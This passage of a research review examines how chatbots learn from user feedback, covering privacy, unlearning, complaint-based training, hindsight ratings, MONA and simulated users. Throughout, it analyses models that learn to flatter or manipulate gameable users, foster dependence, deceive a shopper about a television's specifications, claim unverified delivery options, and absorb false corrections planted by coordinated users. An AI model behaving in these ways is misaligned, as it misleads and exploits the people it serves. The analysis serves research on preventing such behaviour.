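$B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With $C = 1$, a change of length 20 shrinks to length 1, while a change of length 0.5 stays as it is. So no example can move the sum by more than 1, and the noise is large enough to hide a movement of that size. The engineers then add up the privacy loss from all the training steps to get $\varepsilon$. For user-level protection, they combine each user's examples before clipping.

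Large companies have an advantage because the noise is divided by $B$, the number of examples in each batch. A batch a hundred times larger makes the noise in the average a hundred times smaller. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (2024), by Zachary Charles, Arun Ganesh and colleagues, shows that training with user-level privacy is feasible with hundreds of thousands of users, on models with hundreds of millions of parameters, which are far smaller than a commercial assistant.

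How much differential privacy reduces a model's quality depends on the task. Fan Wu, Huseyin Inan and colleagues (2023) applied it to every stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They reported competitive results, but on models from the old GPT-2 family, which learned to write positive film reviews and summarise posts. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025), by Keyu Chen, Hao Tang and colleagues, improved on earlier private methods by up to 15% at $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 5. Because this compares private methods only with each other, it shows that part of the earlier loss in quality came from poor technique, but not how much of the loss remains.

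Private pre-training reduces a model's capability much more. Google trained its 1-billion-parameter model VaultGemma from scratch with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and found no detectable memorisation. Google judged the model about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. A company that starts from an ordinary pre-trained model and uses differential privacy only for user feedback should lose far less capability, because the model already has most of its abilities.

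The loss of accuracy is also uneven. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that accuracy drops most for groups with few examples. After clipping and noise, a model can still learn that thousands of users want shorter answers, but it probably can't learn from one pharmacist's correction of a mistake about an obscure medicine. But clipping each user's influence would also limit what a single hostile user could do.

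Differential privacy covers only the trained model. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from posting images that they could open as files.

### Taking data back

Opting out rarely applies to earlier chats, but Meta may be an exception. In its guide, Engadget found no setting that lets Meta's American users opt out of training. Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, however, describes one in Muse, Meta's assistant, and Meta says that changing it also applies to earlier interactions. This covers how Meta uses the stored chats, but Meta doesn't promise here to change a model that has already learned from them.

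The only sure way to remove a chat's influence is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model from scratch for each request would be far too expensive, but user feedback normally enters in post-training, so a company can go back to the last checkpoint that had seen no user data and repeat only the later stages. This works if the company has kept that checkpoint and knows which chats went into which training run. Removal is harder when each version builds on the one before. New versions of Meta's character chatbot picked up habits from conversations that older versions had written, so a chat can still influence another model's answers after the chat has been deleted.

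Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. A typical method trains the model to give the unwanted text a low probability, while also training it on other text to preserve its abilities. Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods in *MUSE*. Most stopped the model from repeating the text, but only one avoided seriously leaking whether the text had been in the training data. The methods also damaged the model's general ability and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as they would in a product with millions of users.

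Models can often recover information they have supposedly unlearned. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues stored unlearned models' parameters with less precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this step and 83% after it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and then tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

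Deeb and Roger's result concerns facts learned in pre-training. They suggest that information from a later fine-tuning stage may be easier to remove, which gives some hope for user chats. Still, a company that retrains its model every few weeks would have to check after each round that the removed data had not returned.

A company could also limit how long it uses the data. For example, it could train a new version every month on chats from the last 90 days, always starting from the same checkpoint, trained without user data, so that the new model doesn't inherit what the previous one learned. If a user withdraws a chat, the company deletes it from the store, and its direct influence disappears with the next monthly release. Other chats drop out after 90 days anyway. Meta's reward models went out of date quickly, so old chats may be worth less than five-year retention periods suggest. However,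 the company would lose rare examples, and starting again each month costs more than continuing from the latest version.

### What the right to erasure requires

Under the GDPR, people can have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent it relied on or successfully object to its use of the data. The company normally has a month to respond. This right clearly covers stored chats. Whether it covers a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data, and regulators have disagreed about that. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data. Under the European Data Protection Board's stricter Opinion 28/2024, a company can call a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Memorisation tests and differential privacy can therefore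 also help a company show that its model meets this legal standard.

The Board's opinion also says that when a company has developed a model unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase the data or even the model. In the United States, the photo app company Everalbum agreed in a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

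Removing names complicates erasure. If a company can show that it can't tell whose data it holds, the GDPR generally doesn't require it to erase that data on request unless the person provides information that identifies which data is theirs. A European user whose picture was among the 53 could perhaps send OpenAI the original to match, but they would first have to suspect that their picture was included.

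## Can learning from users be made safer by changing what is rewarded?

Williams and colleagues found that filtering out harmful conversations and adding safety data did not reliably stop their simulated chatbots from exploiting users. A company that weighs approval against other rewards can get the weights wrong. Both approaches still reward the model for users' approval. A company could instead keep the conversations but change what the model learns from them. It could train on what users complained about, wait to see how an answer turned out before rating it, or stop rewarding the model for changes it causes in the user.

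### Training on complaints

A thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased, whereas a complaint usually points to a fault. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, though its labels of dissatisfaction matched those of human readers only moderately well (a kappa of 0.50).

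The answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected half of a training pair. GPT-4 then summarises what the user wanted, for example short and direct answers, and writes the preferred half with that summary in view. The main training step is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l))\big)\Big]$$

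This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the implied reward $r_\theta$ from KTO in place of the reward model's score. Training makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely, and the rejected answer $y_l$ less likely, than under the starting model.

On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, training on the user-based data raised Phi 3's length-corrected win rate from 24.3% to 34.9%. Most of that gain probably came from imitating GPT-4. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues instead trained it on GPT-4's answers to standard prompts, with GPT-4 picking the better of two and no users involved. For Qwen 2, the data without users worked slightly better. The complaints look more useful when each model wrote its own training answers, since the user-based data then beat the other data by 1.3 to 4.3 points for all three models.

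Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, do without a stronger model's answers. They begin with 491 cases in which a user complained and was then satisfied by a revision, and train on these pairs as a warm start. After that, each round has two steps:

1. For every logged answer that drew a complaint, the current model writes a fresh answer. It sees the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve.
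2. DPO trains the model to prefer the fresh answer to the logged one.

Other self-improvement methods often compare two of the model's own answers. As the model improves, the two become alike and there is less to learn from the difference. DRIFT avoids this by keeping the real failures fixed. These are the results for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 after two rounds with all the complaints:

| | Before | After the warm start | After DRIFT |
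|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, WildBench score | 48.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
| 7B, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 37.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
| 7B, same, corrected for length | 39.7% | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| 14B, WildBench score | 55.1 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| 14B, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 36.7% | 40.3% | 45.3% |
| 14B, same, corrected for length | 43.6% | 45.8% | 44.9% |

The gains on WildBench come from DRIFT itself. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length removes much of the gain, and the warm start accounts for nearly all of the rest. The 14B model's answers on WildBench also became about 22% longer, which is a concern because wordiness was the most common fault in the answers that UXBench's users disliked.

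It is also unclear how much the users contributed. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint and the instruction to improve from the model as it wrote its fresh answers, the results hardly changed (51.0 on WildBench for the 7B model). The content of the complaints therefore mattered little. DRIFT also worked about as well on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rates the answers. One possible explanation is that the rejected answers in the WildChat data came from older ChatGPT models, and that the newer model would have gained from moving away from almost any of their answers. Training the model to reject logged answers that nobody had complained about would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

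Both methods weaken the incentive to flatter, because pleasing the user isn't directly rewarded, but some incentive remains. Suppose 20% of users complain about a candid assessment of their business plan and 2% complain about a flattering one. If the model gives each kind of answer equally often, ten of every eleven rejected examples will be candid. Even without any thumbs-up ratings, training will then discourage candour far more often than flattery.

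Users who complain can also be asking for something harmful. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers "unfiltered" answers. They added an instruction that the preferred answer should be safe, but acknowledge that this isn't foolproof. Wang and colleagues found no meaningful rise in successful jailbreaks or toxic text after DRIFT, but neither test measures flattery or manipulation.

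### Using what the complaint says

Two newer methods try to learn from the wording of the complaint. One is Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They estimate that users try again with some feedback in 26.5% of their WildChat messages and express satisfaction in only 1.25%.

In the version with user-guided rewrites, the model sees its earlier answer and the user's next message, and writes a revision. A reward model discards any revision it scores below the original, and a second filter removes low-quality examples. DPO then trains the model to prefer the remaining revisions to the original answers. Jin and colleagues found the filtering essential. Average accuracy across four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

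The users in the reasoning experiment were simulated, however, and their complaints were reliable by design. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and human annotators had marked the faulty steps in each solution. The simulated user made remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Real users would sometimes point to a correct step.

The chat experiments have a different weakness. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the real users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from a Llama model. The Llama model was given the surrounding conversation when it wrote each reply, which may have helped the reply fit, but a complaint in the training data still follows an answer that the user never saw.

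Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), asks how likely the model would have been to write each piece of its answer if it had known what the user would say next. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th piece of the answer after reading the conversation so far and the earlier pieces. Let $q_i$ be the probability that it gives to the same piece when it can also see the user's next message. Each piece then gets the score

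$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

The same model computes both probabilities. For $q_i$, its prompt includes the user's next message, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. Training then applies the same policy gradient that Cursor uses for Tab, with $A_i$ in place of the reward, so pieces with positive scores become more likely and pieces with negative scores less likely.

One of their examples is a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

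| Piece of the answer | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma after "YES", where the answer should have stopped. Training makes that comma less likely, so the model becomes more likely to stop after "YES". A thumbs-down would have marked the whole answer as bad, including the correct "YES". When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, such as a request to multiply two numbers after an email draft, the two probabilities are about equal and the model learns almost nothing.

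Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback data, and separately on 14,000 random WildChat conversations:

| | Before | Conversations chosen for feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
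| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the training used neither a stronger model's answers nor a reward model. The gains are therefore better evidence than the WildFeedback results that a model can learn from user messages. They are also a partial answer to the losses that Liu and colleagues found when they trained on complaints. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. The logged answers came from ChatGPT rather than from the models being trained, so the experiment only approximates how the method would run in a live product.

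### What if the user is wrong?

SDPO has no step that checks whether a correction is true. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the user replies that it is Sydney. The effect of training depends on how much that reply lowers the model's probability of "Canberra". If the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, the score is −0.01 and training barely changes the model. If it falls to 0.60, the score is −0.49 and training makes the correct answer less likely for everyone who asks.

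A model that defers too easily to users within a conversation would therefore turn that deference into a lasting change. The danger is probably greatest on obscure subjects, where the model is less certain and few other users will counter a false correction. The prompt also encourages deference, because it instructs the model to use the later message as a guide without suggesting that the message might be mistaken.

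Kleine Buening and colleagues concede that SDPO can't by itself tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt for interpreting what users say, but they don't test this. After training on the conversations chosen for feedback, Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was unchanged at about 36%. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary users, but it doesn't show what a determined group could do. Corrections would give such a group more precise control than the votes in the LLM Hypnosis experiments, because a correction can name the exact falsehood the attacker wants the model to adopt.

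The other methods have some protection. In RLHI, the reward model may reject a revision that introduces an error, if it detects the error. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that automated judges often fail to recognise real corrections, so this filter may also discard those. In DRIFT, if the model generates the fresh answer without seeing the complaint, the answer will probably be Canberra again, and the push towards the new "Canberra" will largely cancel the push away from the old one. If the model has seen the complaint and the instruction to improve, the answer may be Sydney, and DRIFT doesn't check that the fresh answer is better. The DRIFT paper's proof that training improves the model assumes that fresh answers are better often enough.

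SDPO also keeps the deeper problem with approval, because it still trains the model towards what the user wants at that moment, even without a thumbs-up. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. They present this as an advantage, and it is one when the user wants a one-word answer. But if a user wants to hear that their family is plotting against them, the same result means that the method will move the model towards saying so.

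### Could user profiles bring targeting back?

Many requests in RLHI's data get no useful follow-up, so Jin and colleagues use a second method for them. A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a short description of their preferences, called a persona. The assistant is given the persona and writes 64 answers to a request, which a reward model that also sees the persona then scores. DPO trains the assistant to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

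The resulting model won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, more than any alternative Jin and colleagues tried, including training on the same prompts without personas. But AlpacaEval's questions come without a user's history, so this result reflects general quality more than personalisation.

The case for personas is that users differ in ways that averages hide. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 59.8% seemed to prefer expert-level answers, while 24.1% seemed to prefer answers that a beginner could understand. A model trained to suit the majority would serve the beginners badly.

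But a persona also resembles the notes in the simulated therapy study, which told the chatbot whether a user was gullible. In the earlier invented example, 2% of users were gameable, and flattery paid once the chance that a user was gameable exceeded one third. Suppose a persona says "likes reassurance" for 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Among users with that persona, the share who are gameable is

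$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 65\%$$

The model no longer has to work out who will reward flattery, because the persona already contains the clue.

RLHI is safer than the therapy simulation in one respect. The reward comes from a reward model that scores how well an answer suits the persona, so the assistant gets no extra reward when an answer fools a real user. Whether it learns to flatter depends on how the reward model scores answers when a persona includes a phrase like "likes reassurance". If agreement scores higher, the assistant will learn to agree with users who have such personas. And if a company rebuilds the personas from new conversations, a user whom the assistant has made more dependent will have a persona that describes them as wanting more of the same. Jin and colleagues evaluated personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning,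 none of which would reveal this.

A company could limit personas to preferences such as length, level and layout. Since personas are written in ordinary language, staff or users could also read them and delete anything that describes a weakness. These measures would help, but in Williams and colleagues' simulation, a favourite colour was enough for the model to target users once it correlated with favourable ratings. A harmless persona could therefore still help a model identify whom to target if the reward depended on users' reactions.

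SDPO can personalise a model without a written profile of the user, by continuing to train it on that user's replies. In simulations, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. These preferences were harmless, such as short and casual answers, and the judge was told to ignore factual accuracy. The model might adapt just as quickly to a user's delusion, with no written profile for anyone to inspect.

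### Rating an answer after its consequences

Users often rate advice before they know whether it worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is why misleading advice gets rewarded. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the rater a plausible outcome before asking for a rating. A simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a second model simulates what follows, and the rater then judges the conversation.

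Their argument compares two ways of valuing the same conversation. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, $z$ the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $EU(s,z)$ the benefit the user can expect from then on. The two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The first takes the state of the world from the user's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot has just influenced, while the second takes it from a world model $P^W$ that has not been given the chatbot's claims.

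Their shopping task shows the difference. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. The user's benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Suppose the chatbot claims that one television is 8K and the cheapest suitable choice, and the customer is 95% sure that this is true. The customer's expected benefit from buying it is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$, so the lie scores higher than the honest answer, which leads to no purchase and scores 0. When the benefit is calculated using a world model with the correct specifications, the purchase scores −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

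The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If the world model assigns a 30% chance to the television being 8K, the purchase has an expected value of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so honesty still earns the higher reward. The chatbot can't raise the 30% by lying, because the world model doesn't take the conversation as input.

But if the world model wrongly puts the chance at 60%, the purchase is worth +0.2, and training will favour answers that get the customer to buy. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, but it can still be rewarded for steering users towards choices that the simulation overrates.

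Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate both the rater and the world, and collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses). When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings in the shopping task, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit to users fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose and the benefit ended above zero, even when the rater saw only part of the outcome. The model also became less truthful on general tests after training on immediate ratings, and more truthful after training on hindsight ratings. They report that, in an online study with people, the hindsight-trained model improved both the participants' satisfaction and how well their choices served them.

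The shopping task suits the method unusually well because a table lists every product's true features. No such table exists for a quarrel with a sister or a decision to stop taking a medicine. A simulation of those outcomes would rely on a language model's guesses about people's lives, and it would have to cover enough time for the harm to appear, since encouragement to gamble may look fine a week later.

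Hindsight also corrects for false beliefs better than it corrects for altered preferences. Liang and colleagues' formula treats the user's underlying preferences as fixed. Bob, who comes to enjoy conspiracy theories after seeing them, would approve of the outcome in hindsight. Someone who has grown dependent on a companion chatbot might do the same.

Where real outcomes are available, a company can use them instead of simulated ones. Cursor, for example, rewards edits that stay in the code, and a shop can use purchases. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from an assistant that the Chinese retailer JD.com had deployed. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving a high rank to the product the customer had bought. They then trained it on customers' follow-up messages with a method close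 to SDPO. On held-out logs, the share of sessions in which the purchased product came first rose from 26.8% to 42.1%. A language model judged that the new answers dealt with the customer's next concern 60% of the time, up from 55%.

A purchase comes later than a thumbs-up, but still before the customer has tried the product. In Liang and colleagues' task, for example, the deceived customer buys the television. Zhang and colleagues trained on purchases that had already happened, so their model couldn't earn a reward by persuading anyone to buy something. If the company repeats the process with each new version's logs, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the purchases will increasingly reflect what the assistant told people. Refunds and complaints after delivery would be safer signals.

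In one of their own examples, a customer wanted only clothes that could arrive that day, and the original assistant offered sets marked for next-day delivery. The trained model said it had filtered for same-day delivery and mentioned a 30-minute express service, but at least two of its suggestions seem to be the same sets. The judge counted the concern as resolved. The example doesn't show whether the delivery claim was true. The customer would find out that evening, but neither the purchase reward nor the judge's assessment would reflect what they learned.

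### Removing the reward for influence

The remaining proposals change how far ahead training looks, or which effects of an answer count. Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit an action with everything that follows from it, including rewards that come from having changed the user. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, proposes training each action only on its own immediate reward $r^I$ plus an overseer's approval $r^A$:

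$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0} r_{t+k}\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \mathbb{E}\big[r^I_t + r^A_t\big]$$

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still learn useful preparatory steps, but only if the overseer can see their value. The system gets no extra reward for a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand.

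Suppose a lonely user talks to a chatbot in five sessions, and the reward is the chance of a thumbs-up. In the first session, the chatbot can encourage the user to rely on it, which earns 0.5 now and 0.7 in each later session. Or it can suggest that the user also call a friend, which earns 0.4 now and 0.5 in each later session. Over five sessions, encouraging reliance earns 3.3 and suggesting a friend earns 2.4. If training counts only the first session, encouraging reliance still earns more, 0.5 to 0.4. But if an overseer also adds 0.3 to the first-session reward for suggesting a friend, that suggestion earns more, 0.7 to 0.5. In ordinary training, which counts all five sessions, encouraging reliance would still earn more after the same addition, 3.3 to 2.7.

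MONA would still have favored reliance in this example if the overseer had added less than 0.1, because reliance had the higher immediate reward. The MONA paper presents the method as trading reward hacking over many steps for hacking in a single step, which it describes as easier to fix. That trade may help little with user feedback, because chatbot training often scores one reply at a time already, and the harm in Williams and colleagues' simulations appeared in conversations of one or two steps. MONA would help more when a company rewards weeks of continued use, or when agents work for hours before anyone rates the result.

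It also assumes an overseer who can judge each step and whom the model can't easily influence. Users can't fill this role because they are the people being influenced. Paid reviewers might, but they would have to read the conversations. A second model could do it more privately, but it would need to detect subtle manipulation better than GPT-4o-mini did as a filter.

Path-specific objectives, proposed in 2022, also remove the incentive. The designer marks some part of the world as delicate, such as the user's preferences, and the system gets no credit for rewards it obtains by changing that part. For Bob, the designer would calculate the reward as though he still had his original preferences. Showing him conspiracy theories three times would then score −300 instead of +100, however much he had come to like them. Unlike MONA, this method can rule out influence within a single step.

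To do the calculation, the designer needs a causal model of how answers change users and how users' states affect their ratings. The causal model must also predict how a user would have reacted if the system had not changed them, which no log of ratings records. A chatbot is useful largely because it changes what people believe, so if the designer marks all beliefs as delicate, the chatbot gets no credit for explaining a tax form or correcting a mistake. Marking only some beliefs requires the same judgement about good and bad influence that Carroll and colleagues couldn't derive mathematically.

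### How much of the evidence comes from real users?

| Method | What real people supplied | What models supplied, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback and DRIFT | Complaints in WildChat | Labels for the complaints, preferred answers and test scores |
| RLHI | Messages and histories in WildChat, and a human evaluation | The replies that users seem to react to, and all users in the reasoning task |
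| SDPO | Follow-up messages in WildChat | Every user in the personalisation tests |
| Training on JD.com's logs | Purchases and messages from a live product | Labels for the messages, and the judge of whether answers helped |
| RLHS | An online study of the finished model | All ratings and outcomes used in training |
| MONA and path-specific objectives | Apparently no feedback from a product's users | A test on such feedback |

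The complaint-based methods have the most data from real users, but most of it comes from one collection of ChatGPT logs. Three of these papers trained models on overlapping sets of complaints, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. SDPO gives the clearest sign that the users' words themselves helped, because it had no stronger model to imitate. Zhang and colleagues have the most realistic training data, which came from people spending their own money.

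RLHS has the least real training data but the most relevant test, because it measured both whether people were satisfied and whether their choices served them well. The complaint-based methods could be tested the same way. So far, their main results show that a language model prefers the new answers, but a language model, like a person, can be misled by a confident claim about same-day delivery.

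## Can a deployed model be improved without training on its users' conversations?

A company can keep its users' conversations out of training, but it then needs another way to find faults and tell good answers from bad ones. Developers have tried written principles, simulated users, paid panels and summaries of how people use a product. They can also adapt a model to one person without changing it for anyone else.

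### Written principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to replace annotators' judgements about harm with a short list of principles. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and writes a revision, and developers train the model on the revisions. The model then writes pairs of answers to further prompts, and a language model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices, just as they train one on annotators' choices in the standard method. In the original experiments, annotators still judged helpfulness.

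OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, trains reasoning models on written safety rules. A model learns from examples to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the rules scores the trained model's answers.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy this way. Claude had been sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, often by agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Developers wrote artificial conversations in which a user rejects Claude's first assessment or gives Claude a large amount of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

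Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and less often on other subjects too. The test was hard because each model had to continue a real conversation in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic, as though those replies were its own. But Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things changed between the two models.

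The judge is the weak point of the method, because it may share the faults of the model it judges. Suppose a model gives 100 sycophantic answers. A judge that catches 90% of them misses 10. Now suppose the judge misses 40 of the 100 because it shares the model's faults, perhaps because both accept a confident story as true. If it catches 90% of the other 60, it misses 46 in total. If training removes every fault the judge detects, and the same judge then tests the result, the test will show a fall from 54 sycophantic answers to none, when the true fall is from 100 to 46.

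Anthropic used Claude to grade both the answers in training and the final test, so problems that Claude missed in both could have made the improvement look larger than it was. Staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand, on conversations that users had allowed them to read. That makes a large error less likely, but the check could easily have missed a rare kind of sycophancy.

Companies usually write the principles themselves. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a proposal that won a grant from OpenAI, objects that people won't accept a small team's idea of wisdom as legitimate if they had no part in shaping it. It adds that a constitution is too short to cover everything people bring to a chatbot, and that a judge model has to interpret vague words such as "helpful" in ways outsiders can't follow. These problems are real, but training on thumbs-up ratings has most of them too, and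 outsiders can at least read a published principle and argue with it.

A principle also has no effect unless training enforces it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was sycophantic.

### Simulated users

A judge can grade an answer, but an assistant can't practise a whole conversation unless someone replies to it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to play the user, in order to train an assistant that asks what a vague request means before acting on it. Ordinary training discourages such questions because it scores one reply at a time, and a clarifying question contains no solution to score.

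Their "multiturn-aware reward" scores a reply by how the conversation goes afterwards. With $h$ for the conversation so far, $m$ for the reply and $f$ for a possible continuation, it is

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\,\mid\, h,\,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f)\big], \qquad R^* \approx S - \min(\lambda N,\,1) + E$$

GPT-4o-mini plays the user in each continuation, with a goal that the assistant can't see. $S$ measures how well the final result matches a known solution. $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $E$ is a judge model's score from 0 to 1 for how engaging the conversation was.

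Suppose a user wants a program that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say whether to keep the punctuation. If the assistant guesses, the user has to correct it, the final program works half the time, and the conversation is 2,000 tokens long. With $\lambda = 0.0002$ and an engagement score of 0.4, the reward is $0.5 - 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.5$. If the assistant asks first, the program works 80% of the time and the conversation is 1,200 tokens long. With an engagement score of 0.6, the reward is $0.8 - 0.24 + 0.6 = 1.16$. Scored on its own, the question would get a success score of zero because it contains no program.

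Simulating every conversation to its end would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues looked only a few turns ahead, and found that two turns gave a good balance between results and cost. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the same model before training, with and without an instruction to ask questions:

| | Before training | Told to ask questions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
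| Documents (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement score on documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% on the three tasks over the model told to ask questions. The absolute gains are small. In mathematics, for example, the trained model gave eight more correct answers out of 200. The engagement score rose much more, but the reward included a similar score, so the rise mainly shows that the model learned what it was trained to do.

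In another test, 201 paid participants wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with the model's help. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". So practice with a simulated user can teach a skill that real people value, at least in low-stakes writing tasks.

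The model also asked too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but also in 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Some participants said it asked for information they had already given. Cursor's coding agent learned to ask too many questions because asking let it avoid losing reward. Here, the likely cause is that the simulated user was too tolerant of unnecessary questions.

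How closely do simulated users resemble real ones? Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. These are some of the differences between the people and GPT-4o:

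| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Other simulators gave too many details at once, and simulators in general rarely showed anger. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on a combined measure of resemblance to real customers, compared with 92.7 for one group of people measured against another.

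More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate people did worse than most general-purpose models. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how people differ from it, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. As a first step towards closing the gap, it combines pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

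The true gap may be larger than the measured one (76.0 against 92.7). The people in the customer-service study were crowd workers playing assigned roles, and they were probably more patient than someone who had really missed a flight, for example. However, the scale relies partly on counting particular words, so it measures people's behavior only roughly.

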